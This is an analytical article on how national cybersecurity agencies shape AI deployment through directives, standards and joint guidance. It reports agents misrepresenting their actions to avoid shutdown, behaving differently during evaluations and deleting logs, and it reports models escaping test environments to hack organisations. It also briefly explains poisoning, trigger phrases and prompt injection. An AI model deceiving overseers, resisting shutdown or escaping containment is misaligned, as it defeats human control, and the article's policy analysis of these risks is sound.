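# National Cybersecurity Agencies as De Facto Regulators of AI Deployment

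## What a national cybersecurity agency is and does

A national cybersecurity agency is the government body responsible for protecting a country's computer systems. It warns of new software flaws, helps organisations that have been hacked and publishes advice. In many countries it also sets security requirements for government departments, or for companies that run essential services such as power grids and hospitals. Examples are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the United Kingdom, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in Germany, ANSSI in France and ACN in Italy. The BSI opened in 1991, and ACN, the newest of the five, in 2021. All five predate ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022, so the governments that founded them had networks and ordinary software in mind.

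Cybersecurity agencies now also work on artificial intelligence, because AI models are software that people can attack and because both attackers and defenders use them. Few agencies have a legal mandate to regulate AI, but their advice, their technical requirements and, since 2026, their access to unreleased models affect what developers build and what other organisations are willing to install.

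### Basic ideas of computer security

Security specialists usually describe their aim as protecting three properties of information, each defined in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, the part of American federal law on government documents. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. A chatbot breaches it by revealing one customer's conversation to another. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information. An attacker breaches it by changing the patient records from which a medical model learns. Availability means that people can reach the information reliably and in time. A flood of fake requests that knocks a bank's AI assistant offline breaches it. The same law defines the umbrella term, information security, as protection against "unauthorized" access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, so the term presupposes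 that something happens without permission.

No system can withstand every conceivable attacker, so engineers start from a threat model, which describes what they want to protect, who might attack it and what that attacker can already do. If an AI assistant reads and answers a company's email, anyone who can email the company can give the assistant text to read. The threat model therefore has to include every stranger with an email account, as well as more obvious attackers such as intruders who steal an employee's password.

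Secure by design is the principle that manufacturers should build protection into a product from the start and ship it with the safe settings on, instead of leaving customers to add protection later. For example, a developer following this principle would let an email assistant draft replies but require an employee to approve each one before it is sent. A malicious email could still mislead the model, but it could not make the assistant send confidential files to an outsider without that approval. The principle moves responsibility from the user to the manufacturer, so a cybersecurity agency that applies it to AI advises developers on how to build their products as well as customers on how to protect them.

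### Three links between AI and cybersecurity

ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page on the French agency's website, divides the subject into the security of AI systems, the use of AI to improve security, and the use of AI by attackers. Each part gives an agency a different reason to take an interest in AI. If AI systems are targets, the agency will want a say in how developers build them. If attackers use AI, the agency will care who can obtain the strongest models. And if AI can improve defence, the agency will want early access to those models for itself and the organisations it protects.

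AI systems have some weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data so that the model makes certain mistakes or behaves differently when its input contains a secret trigger phrase. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, is closer to conventional espionage. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its development and can remove its safeguards. Standard protections such as access controls help against theft but do much less against prompt injection,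 where the attacker may never enter the system. ANSSI accordingly holds that security doctrine must adapt to the vulnerabilities specific to AI.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), released on 20 November by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, found that AI makes familiar attacks faster, more precise and larger in scale. It produces convincing deepfakes and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. GAO also describes an emerging trend in which AI agents, systems that can take a series of actions on their own, carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

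GAO describes two incidents from 2026, both drawn from industry reporting. In the June incident, an attacker built a laboratory in which several AI agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tested them against different security products and reported which ones escaped detection. In the February incident, someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). AI extended the attack's reach, but the weaknesses were old, and basic precautions would probably have fixed many of them.

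Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders is disputed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and forty-eight other propositions about cyber conflict, and considers how advances in AI might change each. It concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. In a more recent announcement, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that attackers will probably gain first because AI reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack requires. These positions are compatible, since attackers can benefit for some years even if the long-run balance is uncertain, and governments have to plan for those years in any case.

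Defenders have used some form of AI for decades. Newer generative models, which produce text and code, can look for vulnerabilities in source code and sift large volumes of network data quickly, according to GAO. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says AI can also help repair flaws and respond to incidents, which matters most to security teams that are short of staff. But GAO's experts also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. This means there is no agreed test that a hospital could use to compare AI security tools, or that a government could use to judge how dangerous a new model is.

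GAO lists sixteen policy options in response. They include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI security tool initiates, keeping a rule-based fallback for critical functions, and restricting autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until it has passed certification. GAO cannot impose any of these options, but they address when an organisation may let an AI system act on its own, and they do so for cybersecurity reasons.

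### Civilian agencies: CISA and the BSI

The powers of cybersecurity agencies and their place in government differ a good deal from country to country. CISA is a civilian agency within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its main legal instrument is the binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information and systems. The law also allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue emergency directives in response to a substantial threat. According to DHS's *Binding Operational Directive 15-01*, federal agencies must comply, but the directives do not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

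CISA's Directive 26-04, issued in June 2026, requires civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days, ExecutiveGov reported. These are flaws in exposed systems that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. The directive applies directly to contractors only if their contracts require it, but it tells agencies to review those contracts. The same requirements may eventually appear in the contract terms of contractors and cloud providers, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

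Even within government, agencies do not always comply with compulsory directives. A December 2024 directive required agencies to apply a set of secure settings to their cloud software by June 2025. The DHS inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not applied them all, and that 78 were still not compliant in February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). Some agencies had failed to enforce multi-factor authentication, one of the required settings, whose absence helped the attacker in GAO's February case. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to require full and timely implementation. Part of the reason is that the U.S. Code allows the department that oversees the directives to monitor and assist other agencies, but makes the director of the White House budget office responsible for enforcing accountability.

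CISA has little direct power over private companies, and most of that power concerns information. For example, a 2022 law instructed it to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents. Its job does not include breaking into other people's systems.

Germany's BSI, which answers to the interior ministry, is also civilian but has much greater authority over business. A new BSI Act, in force since December 2025, implements the EU's NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for organisations in important sectors. The Act makes the BSI the supervisory authority for the companies concerned and the chief information security officer of the federal administration, according to Euro Security's *NIS-2 implementation* (2025). As chief information security officer, it sets minimum requirements for federal authorities. Greenberg Traurig's *NIS2 in Germany* (2025)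 explains that a company's sector and size together determine whether the Act covers it. Inside Privacy's *Germany Transposes NIS 2 Directive* reports the BSI's estimate that roughly 29,500 companies are covered. The BSI is thus legally a regulator of cybersecurity, and the Act applies to AI only where an AI system is part of the networks and services that a company has to protect.

German legislators went further in 2026. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the government's bill to strengthen cybersecurity, proposed letting the BSI order more kinds of service provider to redirect malicious traffic and requiring digital service providers to pass the BSI's warnings on to affected customers. It gave the more intrusive powers, to forbid the operation of a system or to read, alter and delete data on it, to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the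 Federal Police rather than the BSI. The staffing estimates were 21 new posts for the BSI, 264 for the Criminal Police Office and 90 for the Federal Police. The Bundestag, the lower house, approved the new powers in November, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), and the upper house followed, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported.

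### Agencies under the head of government: ANSSI and ACN

ANSSI belongs to the secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the French prime minister. This gives it standing with every ministry, whereas an agency inside one department has to negotiate with the others. Its formal powers grew in steps. A 2013 law allowed the prime minister to set security rules for "operators of vital importance", such as energy and transport companies, and required them to submit to checks. A 2023 law allowed ANSSI to order action against internet domains that threaten national security, and required software publishers to report significant vulnerabilities to it. ANSSI has no offensive mission, since France leaves cyber operations to its armed forces and intelligence services. ANSSI advocates both applying existing cybersecurity rules to AI and drafting new ones suited to AI systems, but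 this policy position does not give it the power to make the rules.

Italy's ACN, which works under the authority of the prime minister, supervises the companies and public bodies covered by the Italian version of NIS2, and can inspect and fine them. It too leaves offensive operations to the intelligence services and the military. ACN is unusual in that a 2025 Italian law also gave it inspection and penalty powers over AI systems.

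### Agencies inside intelligence services: the NCSC and the NSA

Britain placed its agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), inside GCHQ, the service that intercepts foreign communications. The NCSC opened in 2016 and has almost no power to give orders to anyone outside government. It advises companies and the public, helps manage serious incidents, and gives technical support to the sector regulators, which enforce the security duties of firms in energy, transport and other essential services. The NCSC's work is defensive, but GCHQ also conducts offensive operations, partly through the National Cyber Force, which it runs with the defence ministry.

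The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, both collects foreign intelligence and protects the national security systems that CISA's directives leave out. Under the U.S. Code, these include systems whose use involves intelligence, codes and ciphers, military command or weapons, as well as systems for classified information, but not ordinary payroll, finance or personnel software. A 2022 presidential memorandum authorised the NSA to issue binding directives for national security systems, so its formal authority, like CISA's, covers parts of the government and not private firms in general. The NSA also has close links to offensive work. When the Pentagon created US Cyber Command in 2010 to carry out military operations in computer networks, it put the NSA's director in charge.

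The argument for such an arrangement is that people who spy on foreign hackers know best what those hackers are doing and can warn potential victims sooner. But an intelligence service may also want to use the flaws it finds to get into its targets' systems. That means not telling the manufacturer, who could fix the flaws and make everyone safer, so they remain open to other attackers as well. An AI developer that shows such an agency an unreleased model, or a model's ability to find software flaws, has to consider the agency's interest in exploiting flaws as well as its interest in protecting potential victims.

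### AI safety institutes

Some governments have also created AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain's, founded in 2023, is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American centre at NIST, the national standards institute, has been called CAISI and CAISSI. These institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They examine models' hacking skills, but also dangers that don't involve hacking, such as models deceiving their users or helping to make biological weapons. Most institutes can publish findings and advise ministers but cannot forbid a model's release.

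National cybersecurity agencies have little formal authority over AI. CISA and the NSA can give orders to parts of the American government, the BSI and ANSSI have powers over the security of important companies, and the NCSC mostly gives advice. Only ACN has an express legal role in policing AI systems. Yet developers and their customers constantly deal with these agencies as advisers, certifiers and buyers, and more recently as testers of unreleased models. How far do agencies set up to protect computer systems now decide how AI is deployed?

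## When advice amounts to regulation

How much a cybersecurity agency regulates AI depends partly on what counts as regulation. In the most familiar sense, the state makes a legal rule, such as a speed limit, and punishes people who break it. By that definition, Britain's NCSC regulates almost nothing because it has very little power to give orders. But companies also follow many rules that aren't legally binding, and scholars have looked for a definition that includes these rules without including every influence on behaviour.

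### What counts as regulation

In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), the legal scholar Julia Black defined regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The attempt must follow a stated standard or purpose and aim at an at least roughly defined result. It may involve setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. The definition doesn't require a state or a law, so an industry association that expels members for breaking its code is regulating them. It does require intention, which excludes market forces and social customs. Black argues that if everything that constrains people counted as regulation, almost every question in social science would be about regulation.

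The definition includes attempts that fail. CISA's directive on cloud security settings was ineffective, since most US agencies had not fully carried it out, but it was still regulation in this sense. If only successful attempts counted, nobody could say whether a speed limit was a regulation without first measuring how fast people drive.

Defining regulation as a sustained attempt to change behaviour works well for bodies with legal authority, but it is too broad for others. An agency that publishes a leaflet about passwords every year meets the definition, yet it would be odd to call it a regulator of passwords if nobody reads the leaflet. Unless a law makes a body a regulator, it can only be one through its effects.

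Lawyers use the term "soft law" for rules that are not legally binding but still affect what people do, such as codes of practice and official guidelines. People may follow soft law because they think it sensible, or because they expect a binding rule if they don't. Political scientists say an industry acts in the "shadow of hierarchy" when it restrains itself because the government could impose stricter limits.

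### A four-part test

A body is a de facto regulator of some particular conduct if it meets four conditions:

- No law gives the body power to set, supervise or enforce rules on that conduct.
- The body has issued a recognisable standard, concrete enough for an outsider to check whether a company follows it. "Take AI security seriously" is too vague. "Have an employee approve every email that an AI assistant drafts" is concrete enough.
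- Companies act differently because of the standard. It isn't enough that they already did what it recommends.
- Companies that ignore the standard pay a cost, such as a lost contract or a higher insurance premium.

Advice from a cybersecurity agency amounts to regulation only when a customer, auditor, insurer, court or government penalises companies for ignoring it. If a company ignores advice on prompt injection and then suffers an attack, the harm comes from its weak security rather than from anyone's response to its decision. Similarly, a sailor who ignores a storm warning may lose the boat, but that doesn't make the weather service a regulator of sailing. The warning begins to work like a rule if the harbour master refuses a berth to anyone who sails against it.

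The test applies to particular conduct, so an agency's status can differ from one activity to another. Germany's BSI is a de jure regulator of network security at the companies that the BSI Act covers, because it has legal power over it. It has no general power over how developers train AI models, so it can be at most a de facto regulator of training.

An adviser gives recommendations that people can reject without penalty. Most of what cybersecurity agencies publish for households is advice of this kind.

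A standards body also publishes recommendations, but the companies that will use a standard usually help write it, and the body leaves adoption to them. Once customers or courts treat the standard as a minimum, it can meet all four conditions. Black's definition allows for regulators outside the state, so standards bodies should not be exempt from the label.

A supplier that doesn't meet a large customer's terms loses the sale, but the customer is only choosing a product. Its terms start to resemble regulation when they change what the supplier sells to everyone else. For example, if a developer adds a security feature for one government department and finds it cheaper to maintain a single version, every customer gets the feature.

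### How advice acquires force

An agency without a mandate can rarely impose consequences for ignoring its advice, so someone else has to. The clearest cases come from ordinary cybersecurity, where agencies have given advice for much longer than they have on AI.

Advice becomes binding most directly when a law refers to the agency's standard. The BSI published C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, as a voluntary document in 2016. Since July 2024, German law has allowed healthcare providers and health insurers to process patient data in the cloud only if the service has a C5 attestation or a recognised equivalent. A hospital therefore has to check for one before running patient records through a cloud-based AI tool. Parliament created the obligation, but the BSI writes the criteria and can change what cloud companies have to do by revising them, without a new vote in parliament.

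Contracts can have a similar effect. Cyber Essentials, a basic British security certificate that the NCSC now oversees, is voluntary for most companies, but since 2014 the government has required it from suppliers bidding for certain contracts, including some that involve personal information. A supplier that refuses can't win that work. The requirement covers the supplier's own computers as well as the service it sells, so it reaches further than an ordinary product specification.

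Advice becomes harder to ignore when auditors use it as a checklist. Since 2023, outside reviewers have assessed the critical systems of British government departments against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC can't punish a department for a poor result, but a recommendation that officials could once put off is now recorded as a shortcoming if it isn't met, and the department has to plan how to correct it.

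The evidence that insurance turns agencies' advice into a requirement is mixed. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an American electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, saying that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. Government agencies recommend multi-factor authentication, but insurers also have their own claims records and might have demanded it without the agencies' advice. The link is clearer in Britain, where Cyber Essentials certification includes cyber insurance for organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify all their systems. However, this rewards companies for following the standard, and those that don't can still buy insurance elsewhere.

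In a negligence claim, the injured person argues that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and official advice can help show what reasonable care would have been. In March 2017, the US government's computer emergency team, now part of CISA, warned companies about a serious flaw in widely used web software. The credit agency Equifax received the warning but did not fix all its systems, and attackers stole data on about 147 million people. The people who sued cited the warning, and a federal judge let negligence claims proceed in 2019. Equifax settled, so no court ruled that ignoring the warning was negligent in itself, but the warning made it much harder for Equifax to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

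Finally, companies may follow advice because they fear it will later become law. In 2018 the British government and the NCSC published a voluntary code for connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The government later judged that manufacturers were moving too slowly, and in April 2024 it made three of the thirteen guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers can no longer use the same default password on every device, and they must tell customers how to report flaws and how long security updates will last. The threat of regulation hadn't persuaded enough manufacturers to follow the code, but it may work better next time, now that companies have seen part of such a code become law.

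These cases differ in how much of the power belongs to the agency. The BSI controls the content of a legal requirement, whereas the American team only supplied evidence for a lawsuit. The Equifax warning also fails the test on changed conduct, at least for Equifax, which paid heavily because it did not change enough.

### Italy's ACN: a cybersecurity agency with an AI mandate

Italy gave its cybersecurity agency, ACN, direct legal power over AI. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, names ACN and AgID, the agency that promotes digital technology in public administration, as national authorities for AI (Cleary Gottlieb, *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, 2025). ACN supervises AI systems, can inspect them and impose penalties, and is Italy's point of contact with the EU.

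The law left the details to government decrees. The main one, Legislative Decree 179/2026, appeared on 8 October 2026 and took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. The decree divides the work under the EU's AI Act as follows.

| Authority | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| AgID | Approving and monitoring the bodies that carry out conformity assessments |
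| ACN | Market surveillance of AI systems in general, and contact with the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS (banking, securities and insurance supervisors) | High-risk AI in the financial sector, such as systems that assess creditworthiness |
| Garante (data protection authority) | High-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes |

AgID decides which outside bodies may assess software that picks out faces in a crowd before the software goes on sale, and ACN can inspect it afterwards. If the police use the software to search recordings, the Garante takes over responsibility for market surveillance from ACN.

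The government's draft of the decree, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes ACN's powers in more detail. ACN may demand information from providers and inspect remotely or on site, even without notice. It can open a case on its own initiative or in response to a report of a serious incident, a plausible complaint or a tip from another authority. For minor violations, it may publicly name the company or order it to stop instead of imposing a fine. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine up to a third higher than the original violation would have brought, within the legal maximum. For the most serious violations, which involve using AI that the EU has banned, that maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to ADVANT Nctm's *AI* (2026).

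ACN therefore fails the first condition of the test, because it is a de jure regulator of AI systems, and an unusually strong one. Under the draft, it may also issue guidelines and recommendations, which companies will presumably read differently from NCSC advice because ACN can inspect their offices. But the draft leaves the European AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models untouched, so if ACN publishes advice for developers of those models, it does so as an agency without a mandate.

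Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, has so far had little opportunity to use much of its authority. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to dates between December 2027 and August 2028, and P.Sol. warned in *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act* that the Italian decrees might need updating before they were fully operational. Paolanti (2025) doubted in *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* that ACN and AgID could coordinate surveillance and enforcement without significant investment. Cybersecurity specialists can examine whether an intruder could alter a recruitment system, but finding out whether it treats older applicants unfairly takes different skills.

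A second decree, 160/2026, presumes in civil cases that a violation caused the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). This spares injured people from proving one of the harder parts of a case about an AI system, whose workings the defendant usually understands much better. Rijo (2026) reports in *Italian firms face ad bans over AI-generated content offences* that the decree also made altering high-risk systems a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. If courts come to rely on ACN's guidelines when deciding whether a company has violated its duties, those guidelines will matter even in cases that ACN never investigates.

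### Can a government agency police the government's AI?

The main objection to the Italian arrangement is that ACN answers to the government. The prime minister appoints and can remove its director general. Ministries are also large users of AI, so ACN may have to investigate the government it serves.

Before the law passed, Garante Privacy (2024), the data protection authority, argued that AI affects fundamental rights so deeply that the bodies supervising it should meet strict standards of independence. It suggested, with an obvious interest in the conclusion, that data protection authorities were well placed to supervise AI because they were already independent and dealt with automated decisions. The digital rights group Hermes Center (2024) preferred a new independent authority devoted to AI, which could consider the subject as a whole instead of dividing it among existing bodies with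 other concerns.

The European Commission also raised the matter in November 2024, when it sent Italy a detailed opinion on the draft law. According to Hermes Center (2025), the Commission called on Italy to respect the levels of independence in Directive 2016/680. That directive governs data protection in police work and requires its supervisory authorities to be free from outside influence. The legal scholar Burelli stressed that the infringements in the opinion were only presumed at that stage.

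The reply depends on which AI systems need such an independent supervisor. The AI Act applies the directive's standard to specific high-risk uses in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. Italy gave the Garante oversight of these uses, and Garante Privacy (2026) described its market surveillance role as limited to them. Italy assigned financial AI to supervisors that are also independent. For everything else, the Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but it doesn't forbid governments from choosing an existing agency. ACN's defenders can add that it already inspects companies under Italy's cybersecurity law, whereas a new authority would have had to recruit inspectors.

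This answers the narrow legal complaint well but leaves a large gap. The AI Act also classes as high-risk the systems that help decide who receives public benefits, which pupils a school admits and whom an employer hires. In Italy, ACN is responsible for these systems too. A person who thinks a public office's AI system wrongly denied them a benefit can complain to ACN, which is under the prime minister's authority.

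The draft decree also tied ACN to the government in smaller ways. The prime minister would set ACN's inspection procedures by decree, on a proposal from ACN, and a coordination committee in the prime minister's office could give the authorities common directions for their guidelines. None of this proves that ACN will treat ministries leniently. Its first investigation of a ministry will be better evidence than its formal position within the government.

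In 2023 Spain instead created AESIA, an agency based in A Coruña and devoted to supervising AI. This avoids putting AI under people whose main experience is in cybersecurity. But AESIA is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, so it lacks the independence from ministers that Hermes Center wanted for Italy's authority.

### The Chinese contrast

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also deals with both cybersecurity and AI, but under the test it is a formal regulator rather than a de facto one, because Chinese law openly gives it the job. Rules that the CAC issued with six other government bodies took effect in August 2023 and apply to generative AI services for the Chinese public. Providers must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.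 A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to operate the service.

"Security" covers much more in China than in Europe. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published technical guidance for the assessment, under which providers should test their models with at least 2,000 questions, many of them about political content. Security failures in China include not only those an NCSC adviser would recognise, such as an attacker tricking a chatbot into revealing a password, but also a chatbot giving an ordinary user a forbidden opinion about the Communist Party.

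The committee is closer to a de facto regulator than the CAC is. A provider that ignored its guidance risked failing the assessment, even though the guidance was not law. Soft law can therefore matter even in a state with plenty of binding law, because somebody has to explain what broad legal duties mean in practice. ACN's guidelines could take on the same role in Italy.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic may accept everything above and still object to the term "de facto regulator". Companies listen to experts, customers, journalists and their own engineers, but we don't usually call them regulators. If the term covers everyone whose opinion is risky to ignore, it doesn't distinguish cybersecurity agencies from these other groups. Black makes a related point about definitions of regulation so broad that they become incoherent.

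The sceptic can also argue that an agency has influence through its standards, but the power lies with whoever requires organisations to meet them. The German parliament made C5 compulsory in healthcare and could repeal the requirement. The British government decides which contracts need Cyber Essentials, and Travelers decides whom to insure.

I think this is right about some routes, such as insurance, and wrong about others, such as C5. An insurer can choose among many sources of advice and drop any of them. But the law names the BSI's C5 catalogue, and a cloud company can't choose another agency's criteria unless the authorities recognise them as equivalent. Since the BSI also writes the catalogue and can revise it, it has a good deal of power over cloud companies.

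Companies may also do what an agency recommends for their own reasons, since agencies often write down what well-run companies already do. If most large developers already restrict access to their model weights when an agency advises them to, their behaviour will match the advice but not result from it. The third condition of the test addresses this problem, and it is the hardest to verify.

There is also a political reason to be cautious about calling an agency a regulator. Black warns that "labels are often relied upon to make the argument". People expect a regulator to consult the public, give reasons and accept appeals, so the label can lead them to assume, without argument, that the agency owes all these things. Whether the NCSC should let companies appeal against its advice is a fair question, but the answer should depend on how much harm bad advice could do and whether anyone could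 correct it.

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement. The best test would be advice that departs from what companies were already doing. If developers change course soon after an agency publishes it, and those that sell to the government change more than those that don't, the advice and the consequences of ignoring it are probably responsible. Revisions also provide a test. When an agency drops a recommendation, companies that followed it only because of the agency should start to drop it too, while those that believed in it will keep following it.

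Contracts, insurance questionnaires, audit checklists and court filings can show whether anyone copied the agency's wording, and so whether its advice has a way to become binding in practice, but not whether companies changed their conduct. Finding that out requires studying the companies themselves, preferably including one that understood the advice and refused to follow it. If that company kept its customers, its insurance and its good standing with the government, the agency was only an adviser.

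## Joint guidance on AI security

Since 2023, cybersecurity agencies from several countries have published much of their advice on AI jointly. Private companies have no legal duty to follow this guidance, but it is an obvious starting point for auditors, buyers and lawmakers who want a standard for AI security.

Joint publication gives a company that sells in the UK, Canada and Australia one set of recommendations instead of three. It also makes the advice harder to dismiss as one government's opinion. But every agency has to accept the wording, and agencies with different legal powers will usually find it easier to agree on a principle, such as keeping a person involved in important decisions, than on a detailed rule about which decisions those are.

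### The first guidelines, 2023 and 2024

The series began in November 2023, when the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines were mainly for companies that provide AI systems, whether they train their own models or build on someone else's. They covered design, development, deployment and operation, and applied secure by design principles throughout. For example, the agencies asked providers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to test a model's security before releasing it. The agencies were mostly worried about attackers poisoning the training data, stealing the model or manipulating it with a malicious prompt.

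In April 2024 the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK). The guidance was for organisations that run AI systems someone else has built. Among other things, the agencies told these organisations to require a threat model from the developer. The advice was voluntary, like the earlier guidelines, but it gave customers something specific to ask for, and developers who wanted their business had a reason to provide it.

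### ANSSI's risk analysis, February 2025

The next major document, ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), came out for the Paris AI Action Summit. Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including Germany's BSI, Italy's ACN, Britain's NCSC and agencies from India, Singapore and South Korea. CISA and the NSA did not sign it, so the document lacked the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

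The signatories gave AI users, operators and developers a list of good practices and a longer checklist, and gave policymakers separate advice. They claimed no authority over either group. In a disclaimer, they described the analysis as "only intended to contribute to discussions" on the risks and opportunities of AI, and rejected liability for any harm from using it.

ANSSI and its partners mainly recommended that an organisation first consider how sensitive the intended use is, and then decide how much autonomy the AI system may have and where a person must approve its output. For example, a factory might let an AI system suggest new settings for a machine but have an engineer confirm them. They also advised organisations to limit the use of AI for automating critical actions on other computer systems, to keep a way of working without AI in case it fails, and to map their AI supply chain,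 meaning the suppliers of computing capacity, of models and software, and of data.

The French analysis was new in the series because it began with the decision whether to use AI at all. The earlier guidelines mostly explained how to secure a system that an organisation had already decided to build or install. An organisation following the French analysis might decide not to deploy a planned system because it was too opaque for the task.

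The signatories still thought mainly about attackers. They sorted the threats specific to AI into poisoning, the extraction of confidential data from a model, and evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to make the model malfunction. Four of their five main risk scenarios involve an attacker, including "malfunction in AI system responses", which starts with somebody tampering with the training data. The fifth covers human and organisational failures, in which employees may trust the system too much to notice its mistakes, or an organisation may depend on it so heavily that people can no longer take over.

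The advice to policymakers was more political. The signatories wanted governments to build the capacity to evaluate and certify AI security. They also called for dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, with clearly defined responsibilities for each. That division of labour became harder to maintain once cybersecurity agencies began advising on how AI agents behave.

### Agents inside organisations, May 2026

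An AI agent with access to email, files and payment systems can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on such agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), part of an intelligence service, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It marks the sections that matter most to developers, to vendors and to the organisations that operate agents.

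The agencies described five types of risk:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, so that anyone who takes control of it gets the same access.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor choices during setup, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly, for example by achieving its goal in a way its developer didn't want.
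- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one agent's error can spread to the others.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can work out which of them caused a mistake.

The agencies' main advice was to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They said organisations should extend an agent's autonomy in stages and name who is responsible for its errors. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action. The agencies also suggested asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

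The agencies probably did not expect every organisation to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks. They observed in their introduction that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure. They later recommended that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and approval from a person, advice that an organisation would rarely need if it used agents only for low-risk tasks. On a charitable reading, the agencies stated what they think prudent and then tried to reduce the damage in organisations that go further.

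The most important change from the earlier guidance was the attention to agents that cause harm without an attacker. The agencies gave the example of an agent told to keep a system running for as long as possible, which might switch off security updates because installing them requires a restart. They also warned that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, and may behave differently during evaluations. AI safety researchers had studied such problems for years, but earlier joint guidance had given them little space.

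The examples still reflected the older way of thinking, however. In the scenario that illustrates behaviour risks, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent follows the instruction and deletes the logs, which it has permission to do. The failure lies in letting that person give the order. Attackers also cause the damage in the scenarios for privilege risks and design risks.

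ASD's ACSC and its partners advised organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity programmes instead of as a separate discipline, reasoning that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. This is sensible for a company that already has a security team and doesn't want to build a second one. It also suits the agencies, because if unexpected behaviour by an AI agent is a cybersecurity matter, they are the natural bodies to advise on it, and their area of work grows without any change in the law.

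The Five Eyes agencies followed the May guidance with a joint warning in June 2026, which gave them no new powers over companies. In July, ASD (2026) urged organisations to review the May guidance and told them to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified in September, repeats the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

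### Agents that act without instructions, October 2026

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The companies were testing these models at the time, and nobody had stolen them or tricked them with a malicious email. Advice on keeping intruders out was therefore of limited use, and advice for the companies' customers applied too late in the process.

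In October three American bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST took part through CAISSI, its AI testing centre, so an AI safety institute worked on the document alongside two cybersecurity agencies. The document covers "super intelligence" (SI), now the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, a much smaller audience than that of the May guidance. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

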